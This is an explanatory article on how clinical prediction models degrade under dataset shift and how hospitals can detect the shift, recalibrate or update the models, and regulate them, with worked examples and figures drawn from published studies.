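The researchers then distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, for instance with blur, noise or a change of contrast. The test on the compressed numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the scores in 52%. But the change in the network's average predicted probabilities was the best predictor of how much a distortion would worsen the Brier score. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other distortions. The same measure was worse than such a guess at predicting the loss of AUROC. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before it chooses a test.

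These distortions were made digitally, not by real scanners. The two networks also ranked patients less well than the researchers had required in advance, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 against a minimum of 0.75. Two other networks that met the requirement gave the same result for changes that could not affect the predictions.

An input alarm means that the new data differ from the reference data by more than chance would explain. The cause may be a new analyser, a new coding rule or different patients, and the alarm doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse. Predictions can become wrong without triggering an alarm, because better treatment can change patients' outcomes without changing any input.

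An alarm is still a good reason to collect outcomes. Kore and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to pay experts to label a new sample of cases, and when to change how the hospital selects the sample. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts for men and 20% of its alerts for women are false, and the hospital accepts at most 10% overall. Every month the hospital checks the alerts of 90 men and 10 women, a mix that used to match its patients, and finds that 9.2% are false. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true figure is 18.8%, but the hospital will keep measuring 9.2% until someone notices that the patients have changed.

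## How can a model be adjusted once the data have shifted?

The easiest repair is to fix the data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that correcting technical errors, such as those a new data standard introduces, can sometimes restore a model's performance. Mapping replaced codes to shared concepts also fixes the data and leaves the model unchanged. If the patients or their risks have changed, the model itself needs adjusting. Correcting for label shift can require as little as one number, whereas relearning every weight takes hundreds or thousands of patients with known outcomes.

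### Correcting for a new prevalence

By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient with inputs x are:

P(Y=1 | x) ÷ P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) ÷ P(x | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) ÷ P(Y=0)]

The first bracket compares how common these inputs are among patients with and without sepsis. Label shift leaves it unchanged. The second bracket is the prevalence odds, so replacing the old prevalence odds with the new ones corrects the prediction. Suppose the prevalence falls from 10% to 5% and the model gives a patient a risk of 20%:

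old odds = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

correction = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 0.474

new odds = 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118

new risk = 0.118 ÷ 1.118 = 10.6%

In a logistic model, the same correction adds ln 0.474, or −0.75, to the intercept and leaves the other weights unchanged. Patients keep the same ranking by predicted risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* used this correction to compare two risk models fairly. One model was developed with data from men of whom 45.6% had significant cancer; for the other, the figure was 24.5%. The correction multiplies the first model's odds by 0.39, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 28%. According to the paper, the correction relies on assumptions about the two populations that might not hold.

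Some models need a correction before anyone uses them. Researchers often train a model on equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome, which gives the training data an artificial prevalence of 50%. *Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk*, a November 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis, used such a sample and provides separate baselines for populations in which 5%, 10% or 15% of patients bleed.

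Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect of a new prevalence on 30 medical image classification tasks. They trained networks on roughly balanced data and tested them on images in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew. Temperature scaling, the most popular method of recalibrating neural networks, couldn't correct this. It divides every log-odds by the same number, so a risk of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, always stays at 50%.

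Adding a constant for each class, fitted using the expected new prevalence, kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. The method still worked with slightly wrong prevalences. However, the researchers created the imbalance by leaving out images, which kept P(X | Y) the same, and this isn't guaranteed in a real hospital. Only one of 53 earlier papers that used the same image collections mentioned recalibration.

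The prevalence may also change by different amounts in different groups, for example if a disease becomes rarer only among the young. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) accounts for this by letting the prevalence depend on characteristics such as age and sex. In tests with artificial shifts in intensive-care data, its method performed better than a competing one in some settings and worse in others.

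### Estimating the prevalence without outcomes

A hospital often doesn't know the new prevalence, because the outcomes are not in yet. It does know how many alerts the model raises. If label shift is the only change, the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, so:

share of alerts = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

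prevalence = (share of alerts − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The model in the opening section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If it raises alerts for 135 of 1,000 new patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 5%. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each outcome. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each outcome for patients with each true outcome.

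Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the data grow, under three conditions:

- The shift is a pure label shift.
- Every outcome in the new data also occurred in the old data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, this means that the model doesn't raise alerts equally often for patients with and without the disease.

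This correction works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix already includes the model's errors. But a weak model makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error of the alert share is 1.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.70 raises it to 1.5. The 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 2% to 8%. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 130%, the divisor would be 0.30 and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

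Reviewing the charts of 200 randomly chosen patients would give about the same precision as using the 1,000 patients without outcomes, without assuming label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a change in prevalence takes fewer known outcomes than detecting conditional shift.

An alternative method uses the predicted risks instead of the alerts. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed these steps:

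1. Start with the old prevalence.
2. Correct every new patient's risk with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected risks as the next estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

They compared both methods on artificial data, using a neural network that had learned from two equally common classes. When the true prevalence in the test data was 10%, repeated averaging estimated it at 14.7% and the confusion matrix at 18.1%. The second error may be partly due to filling in the matrix with the cases the network had learned from, on which a network usually makes fewer mistakes. Even these rough estimates raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6% with the averaging method and 93.1% with the matrix, compared with 94.0% when the true prevalence was used. However, the averaging method needs reasonably accurate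 risks to start with.

Both methods go wrong if something besides the prevalence has changed. Suppose a new analyser lowers the specificity from 90% to 88% while the prevalence is 5%. The model then raises 154 alerts per 1,000 patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 7.7%. Correcting the risks with this figure would make the predictions worse. Something similar happened in the microscope study of dividing cells described earlier.

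*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes a test that a hospital can use, as outcomes arrive, to choose between the old model and a correction fixed in advance. For each patient, the hospital divides the probability that the corrected model gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the old model gave to it. For a patient whose risk the correction lowers from 20% to 10.6%, the ratio is 0.106 ÷ 0.20 = 0.53 if she develops sepsis and 0.894 ÷ 0.80 = 1.12 if she doesn't. The hospital then multiplies the ratios of all patients. If the old risks are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the hospital checks it. If the corrected risks are right, the product takes about 93 such patients on average to reach 20.

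If the product stays below 20, the result is inconclusive, because the correction may be wrong or there may be too few patients. The test also doesn't measure the size of the shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) recommends the confusion-matrix method for that.

### Reweighting old patients

Covariate shift calls for a different correction, because only the mix of patients has changed. Let e(x) be a model's average error for patients with inputs x. Its average error on the new patients is:

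sum over x of P_new(x) × e(x) = sum over x of P_old(x) × [P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old patients, with each patient weighted by P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x). A developer can therefore use these weighted patients and their recorded outcomes to train or test a model for the new population. This method, called importance weighting, needs the new patients' inputs but not their outcomes.

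With thousands of inputs, nobody can count how often each combination occurs. A classifier that distinguishes patients in the old data from those in the new data, like the one used to detect shift, can provide the weights. If both groups are the same size and the classifier gives a patient in the old data an 80% chance of being from the new data, her weight is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4.

The method fails when the patients in the old and new data barely overlap. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients from the old data if the share of people over 80 rises. The effective number of patients, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), is roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise average.

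| Share over 80, old → new | Weight of those over 80 | Weight of the others | Effective number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 2 | 0.75 | 800 |
| 1% → 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |
| 0% → 50% | undefined | 0.50 | – |

In the second row, ten people carry half the total weight, so one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate at the new hospital by five percentage points. In the third row, the old data contain no information about half of the new patients, and weighting cannot supply it. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the value for the old population. Lee and colleagues, who reweighted patients from before the switch to ICD-10, kept the sum of the weights close to the number of patients because very large or small weights can make training unstable.

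A trivial difference, such as a changed item number, can also make the weights useless, because it lets the classifier identify every old patient and all the weights fall to nearly zero.

Weighting isn't always worth the loss of precision. It helps only when the model is an imperfect approximation of P(Y | X), by making the model fit better for values of X that are common among the new patients.

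Missing outcomes complicate the calculation, because doctors don't test patients at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied this with a model trained at one hospital in a large intensive-care database. The outcomes included raised troponin and BNP, which appear in the record only for patients whose doctors ordered the test within 24 hours. If doctors mostly test patients with chest pain, weighting the tested patients by age will not make them resemble everyone on the ward. The analysis also has to account for each patient's chance of being tested, and it fails for any kind of patient that doctors never test.

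### Using new outcomes: baseline, slope or full refit

When outcomes from the new period are available, a hospital can correct the model directly. If L is the log-odds from the original model, the standard options are:

- **Intercept recalibration:** new log-odds = a + L
- **Logistic recalibration:** new log-odds = a + b × L
- **Refitting:** estimate the baseline and every weight again

The first option has the same form as the odds correction, but the constant *a* comes from observed outcomes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses *a* so that the average corrected risk in a pilot group equals the share of that group who had the outcome. This corrects for label shift and for a conditional shift that changes everyone's odds by the same factor, as better anaesthesia might. The pilot delays the correction, by at least two years if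 the model predicts what happens within two years.

The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. For example, noisy bedside glucose readings make high predictions too high and low ones too low, and a slope below 1 pulls both towards the middle. Only refitting can correct a shift that affects some inputs and not others, such as a new drug for one disease.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied all three options to a model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. These are some of the weights:

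| Input | Original | Intercept recalibration | Logistic recalibration | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injection instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Logistic recalibration multiplied every weight by about 0.75. In the refitted model, the advantage of sperm injection disappeared, and male infertility went from slightly lowering the chance of a birth to slightly raising it. This reversal may reflect better treatment, but it may also be noise, since refitting estimates many more numbers than recalibration does.

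### A test for choosing the update

A closed testing procedure chooses the smallest update that the data support. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, extended it to models with more than two outcomes. The procedure compares the refitted model with each simpler version in turn, using the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gave the observed outcomes a higher probability. The test value is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods. If that value is too small to rule out chance, the procedure stops and keeps the simpler version.

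Here is a made-up example for a model with 14 inputs and a baseline:

| Version | Log-likelihood | Twice the gap to the refit | Value needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −420 | 44 | 25.0 |
| Intercept recalibration | −405 | 14 | 23.7 |
| Logistic recalibration | −404 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Refit | −398 | – | – |

The refit is clearly better than the original model, so the procedure continues. The refit isn't clearly better than intercept recalibration, so the procedure stops before the third row and changes only the baseline.

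With enough patients, even a model that recalibration has greatly improved may fail the test. Van Calster and his co-authors updated a model for early pregnancies that don't show on ultrasound. The model was developed on only 197 women, 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. Recalibration on newer data strongly improved its performance, but the procedure still selected a refit. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied the same procedure to two models that predict death after heart-valve implantation.

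### Recent data or all data

The most recent patients resemble future ones most closely, but using only them leaves less data for updating a model. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this trade-off on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on American patients from 2007–2009, 17.8% of whom died. They then simulated updates every three months on 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, 13.2% of whom died. Each update used either the latest three months of transplants or the latest two years.

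| Strategy | Brier score, 3 months of data | Calibration slope, 3 months | Brier score, 2 years of data | Calibration slope, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

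With three months of data, refitting was no better than leaving the model unchanged. The refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.02, so differences between its predictions were almost meaningless. Each refit had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Two years of data largely solved this problem. Intercept recalibration estimated only one number and did equally well with three months or two years of data.

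The closed testing procedure didn't prevent bad refits, because a refit can fit the latest patients significantly better and still predict the next ones worse. With three months of data, the procedure chose a refit in five of 12 updates.

The researchers updated the model for each quarter with data from the previous quarter's patients. This gave all the updates an advantage they wouldn't have in a hospital. One-year survival isn't known until a year has passed, so a hospital's data would be at least a year older.

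Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, train one model on old data and another on new data, then use logistic regression to weight their predictions. If the old model has become useless, its weight can fall towards zero, but re-estimating that weight requires new outcomes.

### Training methods meant to resist shift

The methods described so far adjust a model after a shift. Domain generalisation tries to prevent the loss of performance by training on data from several periods or hospitals and favouring patterns that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation also uses data from new patients whose outcomes aren't known yet.

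*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted death, a long stay, mechanical ventilation and sepsis. When networks trained on 2008–2010 data were not updated, their performance fell most for sepsis, where the AUROC was 0.090 lower in 2017–2019.

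The researchers then trained networks on data from 2008–2016, using ordinary training and five special methods. Some of these methods penalise a network if its internal signals differ between periods, and one gives more weight to the period with the largest errors. For the adaptation methods, the researchers also used the inputs of 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. Some of the networks performed significantly better than those trained ordinarily on the same years and others significantly worse, but the AUROC never differed by more than 0.05.

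For sepsis, Guo and his co-authors translated the results into errors among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training data and method | Tested on | Missed cases | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 new patients without outcomes, adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
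| 2017–2019, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding newer outcomes to the training data prevented two missed cases and three false alerts. The adaptation method prevented one more false alert.

These methods assume that a good model's internal signals should look the same in every period. But if sepsis becomes rarer, the signals should look different, and forcing them to match can remove real information about patients. Earlier work showed that such matching fails when the outcome's frequency, or its relationship to the inputs, changes. When the researchers chose settings by performance on held-out patients, the best settings were usually so weak that the methods hardly affected training, and stronger settings didn't help.

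Lee and colleagues found the same for heart failure across the switch to ICD-10. A standard network had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.5905 at 360 days, compared with 0.5906 for domain generalisation, 0.5896 for domain adaptation and 0.5968 for reweighting the old patients.

### Foundation models trained on health records

Training on far more patients has shown more promise. In a 2023 study at Stanford, Guo and colleagues tested a foundation model trained on the records of up to 1.8 million patients. They kept the model fixed and used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers, then trained a small logistic regression on those numbers for each outcome.

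The loss of AUROC, which averaged 3% with the foundation model and 7% without it, varied by outcome. For long hospital stays, it was 1.3% with the foundation model and 4.5% without it. For transfers to intensive care in 2017–2021, it was 3.3% and 8.0%. But for readmission within 30 days, the foundation model lost more than the simpler model (7.3% compared with 4.4%) and didn't outperform it even in the original years. Calibration was better for some outcomes and worse for others, so a hospital might still have to recalibrate.

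The foundation model performed better when trained on data from more patients. But the larger datasets also included more recent years, so some of the improvement may come from newer data.

Foundation models have since grown, and some now use general-purpose language models. The 2026 study by Hegselmann and colleagues described earlier tested such models on new patients and unfamiliar codes, but it doesn't show how quickly their performance declines over time at one hospital.

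### ADAPT: borrowing from older models

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method called ADAPT, which prepares a model for future shifts by using the models of earlier years. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic model to each past year and to half of the current year's patients.
2. Form mixtures of these models by averaging their weights in different proportions. Keep only the mixtures that predict the other half of the current patients well enough.
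3. Treat the remaining mixtures as possible futures, and choose the model that does best in the worst of them, compared with the current year's model.

An approximation simplifies the third step to choosing the permitted mixture closest to the current year's model. Suppose a diagnosis has weights of 0.5 and 0.6 in the models from past years, and 0.2 in the current year's model, which is based on a small number of patients. If only mixtures with a weight of at least 0.4 predict the held-out patients well enough, ADAPT chooses 0.4.

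Under this rule, ADAPT also leaves the current model unchanged if that model performs at least as well on the held-out patients as the best mixture of past models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stabilizing a noisy model with older ones, rather than from predicting any particular change. The method helps protect privacy because it needs only the weights of past models, not the old patients' records.

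Xiong and colleagues first tested ADAPT on simulated data with 15 periods and 100 inputs. To imitate a coding change, they mixed the true weights with random numbers in period 8. Every method did worse when trained on data from before the change and tested on data from after it, but ADAPT declined more slowly. The simulation changed only the relationship between inputs and outcome (conditional shift), whereas a new coding system also changes the inputs. ADAPT's mathematics assumes that the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

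The test on real records involved predicting suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses. The researchers used data on 412,943 patients from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and 235,097 from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. They had already grouped the ICD codes into broader diagnoses. Every Duke result comes from a model trained at Mass General Brigham.

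| Method | AUROC, same year, Mass General Brigham | AUROC of older models in 2020, Mass General Brigham | AUROC of older models in 2020, Duke | Loss after eight years, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

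The loss in the last column is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that a model loses compared with one trained in the test year. Maximin, which optimizes for the worst case among all past years without checking which are still plausible, had the smallest loss because its AUROC was the closest to 0.5 to begin with.

ADAPT's performance also dropped little across the coding switch. In the 2020 test, its AUROC was 0.869 with training data up to 2016 and 0.863 with training data up to 2015. A competing method that borrows from similar years scored 0.850 and 0.833.

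ADAPT's AUROC was 0.015 to 0.035 higher than that of the closest practical alternative, pooling all the years. The study doesn't report calibration. It included 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every one who had made one, so the predicted risks would need an odds correction before a clinic could use them. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a truly new event, such as another pandemic, would require other methods.

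### How an update can do harm

There is little evidence from live use on how often updates go wrong. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites a 2024 review in which the evidence for automated retraining came largely from past or simulated data.

As described earlier, updating a model can be harmful when it learns from outcomes it has helped to prevent. The harm depends on the type of update. Recalibrating the intercept lowers the predictions for everyone, including untreated patients, while refitting the model lowers the weights of the variables that marked the treated patients as high-risk.

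Updating a model can also make it less accurate for rare groups of patients. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's patients have a dangerous inherited disease. About 25 of 5,000 earlier patients would have it, but probably at most one of the latest 250. Many models have a penalty that pulls weights towards zero unless the data support them. Refitting such a model on only the latest patients would remove most of the weight for the disease, but the overall AUROC would hardly change.

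A safer penalty pulls each weight towards its old, recalibrated value instead of zero. The weight for the rare disease then stays close to that value until there is evidence against it. Van Calster and colleagues found that this kind of penalty improved calibration in their pregnancy model.

An update can change who gets an alert even if the ranking stays the same. In *Independent external validation and comparison of prevalent diabetes risk prediction models*, a South African study, the best threshold for the same model changed after the researchers adjusted its intercept. For example, the odds correction for a fall in prevalence from 10% to 5% lowers a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 7.7%. If the hospital keeps its alert threshold at 15%, only patients whose predicted risk was above 27% before the correction still trigger an alert.

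Whether to move the threshold depends on the reason for it. If the hospital wants to find the same share of septic patients as before, the threshold has to fall to 7.7%. If 15% is the risk above which treatment does more good than harm, it should stay, and the patients who no longer trigger an alert are those for whom treatment is no longer worthwhile. In that case the threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error:

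threshold = cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alert, the alert threshold is a predicted risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10% at any prevalence. Godau and colleagues recommend basing thresholds on how bad each error is, because thresholds tuned on their original data didn't work well when the prevalence changed. This method works only if the predicted risks are well calibrated, so the hospital has to recalibrate the model first.

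## Who has to watch deployed models, and what do they do in practice?

Each correction described above needs someone who knows that the data have changed, someone with permission to change the model, and someone to pay for the work, and these are seldom the same person. A laboratory manager knows when a new analyser will arrive but may not know that the hospital's sepsis model uses lactate. The model's developer knows its inputs and weights but not which analyser each customer owns. A regulator sees neither the laboratory's equipment nor the model's workings directly and depends on what the manager and developer report.

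Incident reports reveal only some failures. American manufacturers have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. Staff can usually see when an infusion pump has failed, but when a model starts to underestimate risk and raises no alert for a patient, nobody on the ward knows that it should have. Michigan's nurses noticed a problem with their sepsis model because it raised too many alerts, and they would have had more trouble noticing too few.

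### Planned changes in the United States

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another review.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version, names three kinds of change that suit such a plan:

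- retraining the model to improve its performance, on new data from the intended patients and with the same type and range of input signal
- accepting new sources of the same type of signal or, to a limited extent, new types of input
- extending the device to a subgroup of the original patients, after retraining on more data from that subgroup

The second kind could cover a scanner from another maker, so the developer of a retinal model could plan for the failure that De Fauw and colleagues saw on the Spectralis. The plan has to set acceptance criteria in advance. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer may retrain an imaging system to find possible cancers faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a new dose of the imaging drug requires one because it wasn't in the plan.

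Updates can be automatic and can differ between hospitals, but the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for automatic ones. For the alignment of mammography scores described earlier, a boundary might be the largest change in scores allowed without a person's approval.

These plans are optional. They let a manufacturer respond to a shift it has foreseen, but they don't help much with a new disease or an unexpected payment rule. They also don't allow a hospital to retrain a manufacturer's product.

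### The FDA's work on monitoring

The FDA has been collecting opinions on how to monitor devices after sale. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which closed on 1 December 2025, asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It notes that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and states that it is not a proposal for new policy. In August 2026, the agency asked similar questions about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

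The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, a full year of data won't exist before March 2028.

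The contract gives nobody new enforcement powers. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, did not name any participating hospitals or give a timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The results may also look better than typical practice, since hospitals that volunteer probably have more staff and better data than others.

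Separately, ECRI has expanded its network for reporting device problems to include errors involving AI. This may bring in cases that manufacturers never hear about, but only if someone notices the error.

### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents, and also any significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious ones if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The second duty is better suited to dataset shift, because a model that is getting worse tends to produce many small errors rather than one obvious accident.

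The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most clinical applications, as Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, point out. It divides the work between the developer and the hospital:

- The developer has to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.
- The hospital has to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, report risks, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.
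- Where the hospital controls the input data, it has to make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- The hospital also has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out.

Most of this does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals in the EU have no duty under the AI Act to check whether a new analyser has made a model less accurate.

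In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In 2023, the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles for change control plans. The MHRA is still developing its approach to newer products. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials discussing frameworks for generative AI in October 2026.

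Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that all three jurisdictions moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. He expects this to benefit patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

### Models outside device law

Many hospital models are not legally medical devices. American law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if it doesn't analyse signals or images, such as X-rays, and if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. A risk score that lists its inputs and their weights may be exempt. Models for billing and scheduling are not medical devices either.

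Nobody seems to know how many deployed models count as devices and how many don't. MedTech Dive notes that a study of a 2023 hospital survey didn't show how many of the predictive models in use were devices. ECRI has warned Congress that reporting isn't mandatory for products outside device law, according to HIT Consultant's *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health* (2026).

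Record software has its own certification rules, which matter because most hospitals get models from the company that supplies this software. ECRI describes a proposal, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres build for themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. EU law already exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from many requirements, under certain conditions. For example, the hospital must review its experience with the device and correct any problems.

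### What hospitals say they do

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they check them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, in which 61% of those with such models had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested for bias. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that in 2024, 82% tested for accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% monitored models after introducing them.

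A hospital with ten models could count towards the 79% even if it monitored only one. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, found that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models. The 79% also leaves out hospitals without predictive models. Since 71% of hospitals used them, about 56% of all hospitals reported any monitoring. These answers are self-reported and don't show whether a hospital recalculated calibration every month or looked at a dashboard once.

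Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating models. This can bring in more expertise, but each group may assume that another is checking.

Larger organisations are better placed to monitor deployed models. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* (2025) reports that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. But Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems used AI and fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

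### A pathology tool in Geneva

Geneva University Hospitals have published an unusually detailed account of their routine in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026). The hospitals built a tool to find *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, on stained slides. It analyses about 100 slides a week and shows pathologists the most suspicious areas.

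Before routine use, the tool had to meet criteria the team had set in advance. One was an average confidence score of at least 2.7 out of 3 from the pathologists. The first version scored 2.5, mostly because of false positives. Filtering out artefacts raised the score to 2.6, and retraining on areas pathologists had flagged raised it to 2.93. Another criterion was an analysis time of at most five minutes per slide, and the tool took just under two.

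The team now monitors the tool in several ways:

- Every quarter, and after events such as a scanner software update, staff select four representative slides per scanner model and check that the tool's results are consistent and agree with the diagnosis.
- Software continuously measures slide quality, to detect changes in staining or scanning.
- The team tracks the scores of positive and negative slides separately, along with the ratio of positive to negative results.
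- Pathologists can mark errors in the program they use to view slides.

The quarterly check can reveal a gross failure but would probably miss a modest decline. If the tool misread one slide in ten from a particular scanner, all four slides would still pass about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ = 66%). The ratio of results uses far more slides. In a two-week survey before the tool's release, 19% of slides were positive. With 100 slides a week, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if more than 31% of a week's slides were positive. Over a quarter, with about 1,300 slides, 23% would be enough.

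When something changes, the team first looks for a cause outside the tool, because the software stays the same. If a stain has become paler, correcting the stain is better than retraining the network, because a modified tool must be validated again.

The amount of retesting depends on the change. A new scanner model requires full revalidation. If a scanner is replaced with one of the same model, the team may only need to compare colours on a reference slide and check that the tool's results stay within set limits. Janowczyk and colleagues recommend processing some slides on both the old and new systems, and moving to the new one gradually once the results agree.

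The guide lists ten roles but says that a smaller hospital could manage with three functions:

- a pathologist to judge whether the results are right and useful
- an engineer to maintain the software and its monitoring
- a quality officer to handle documentation and audits

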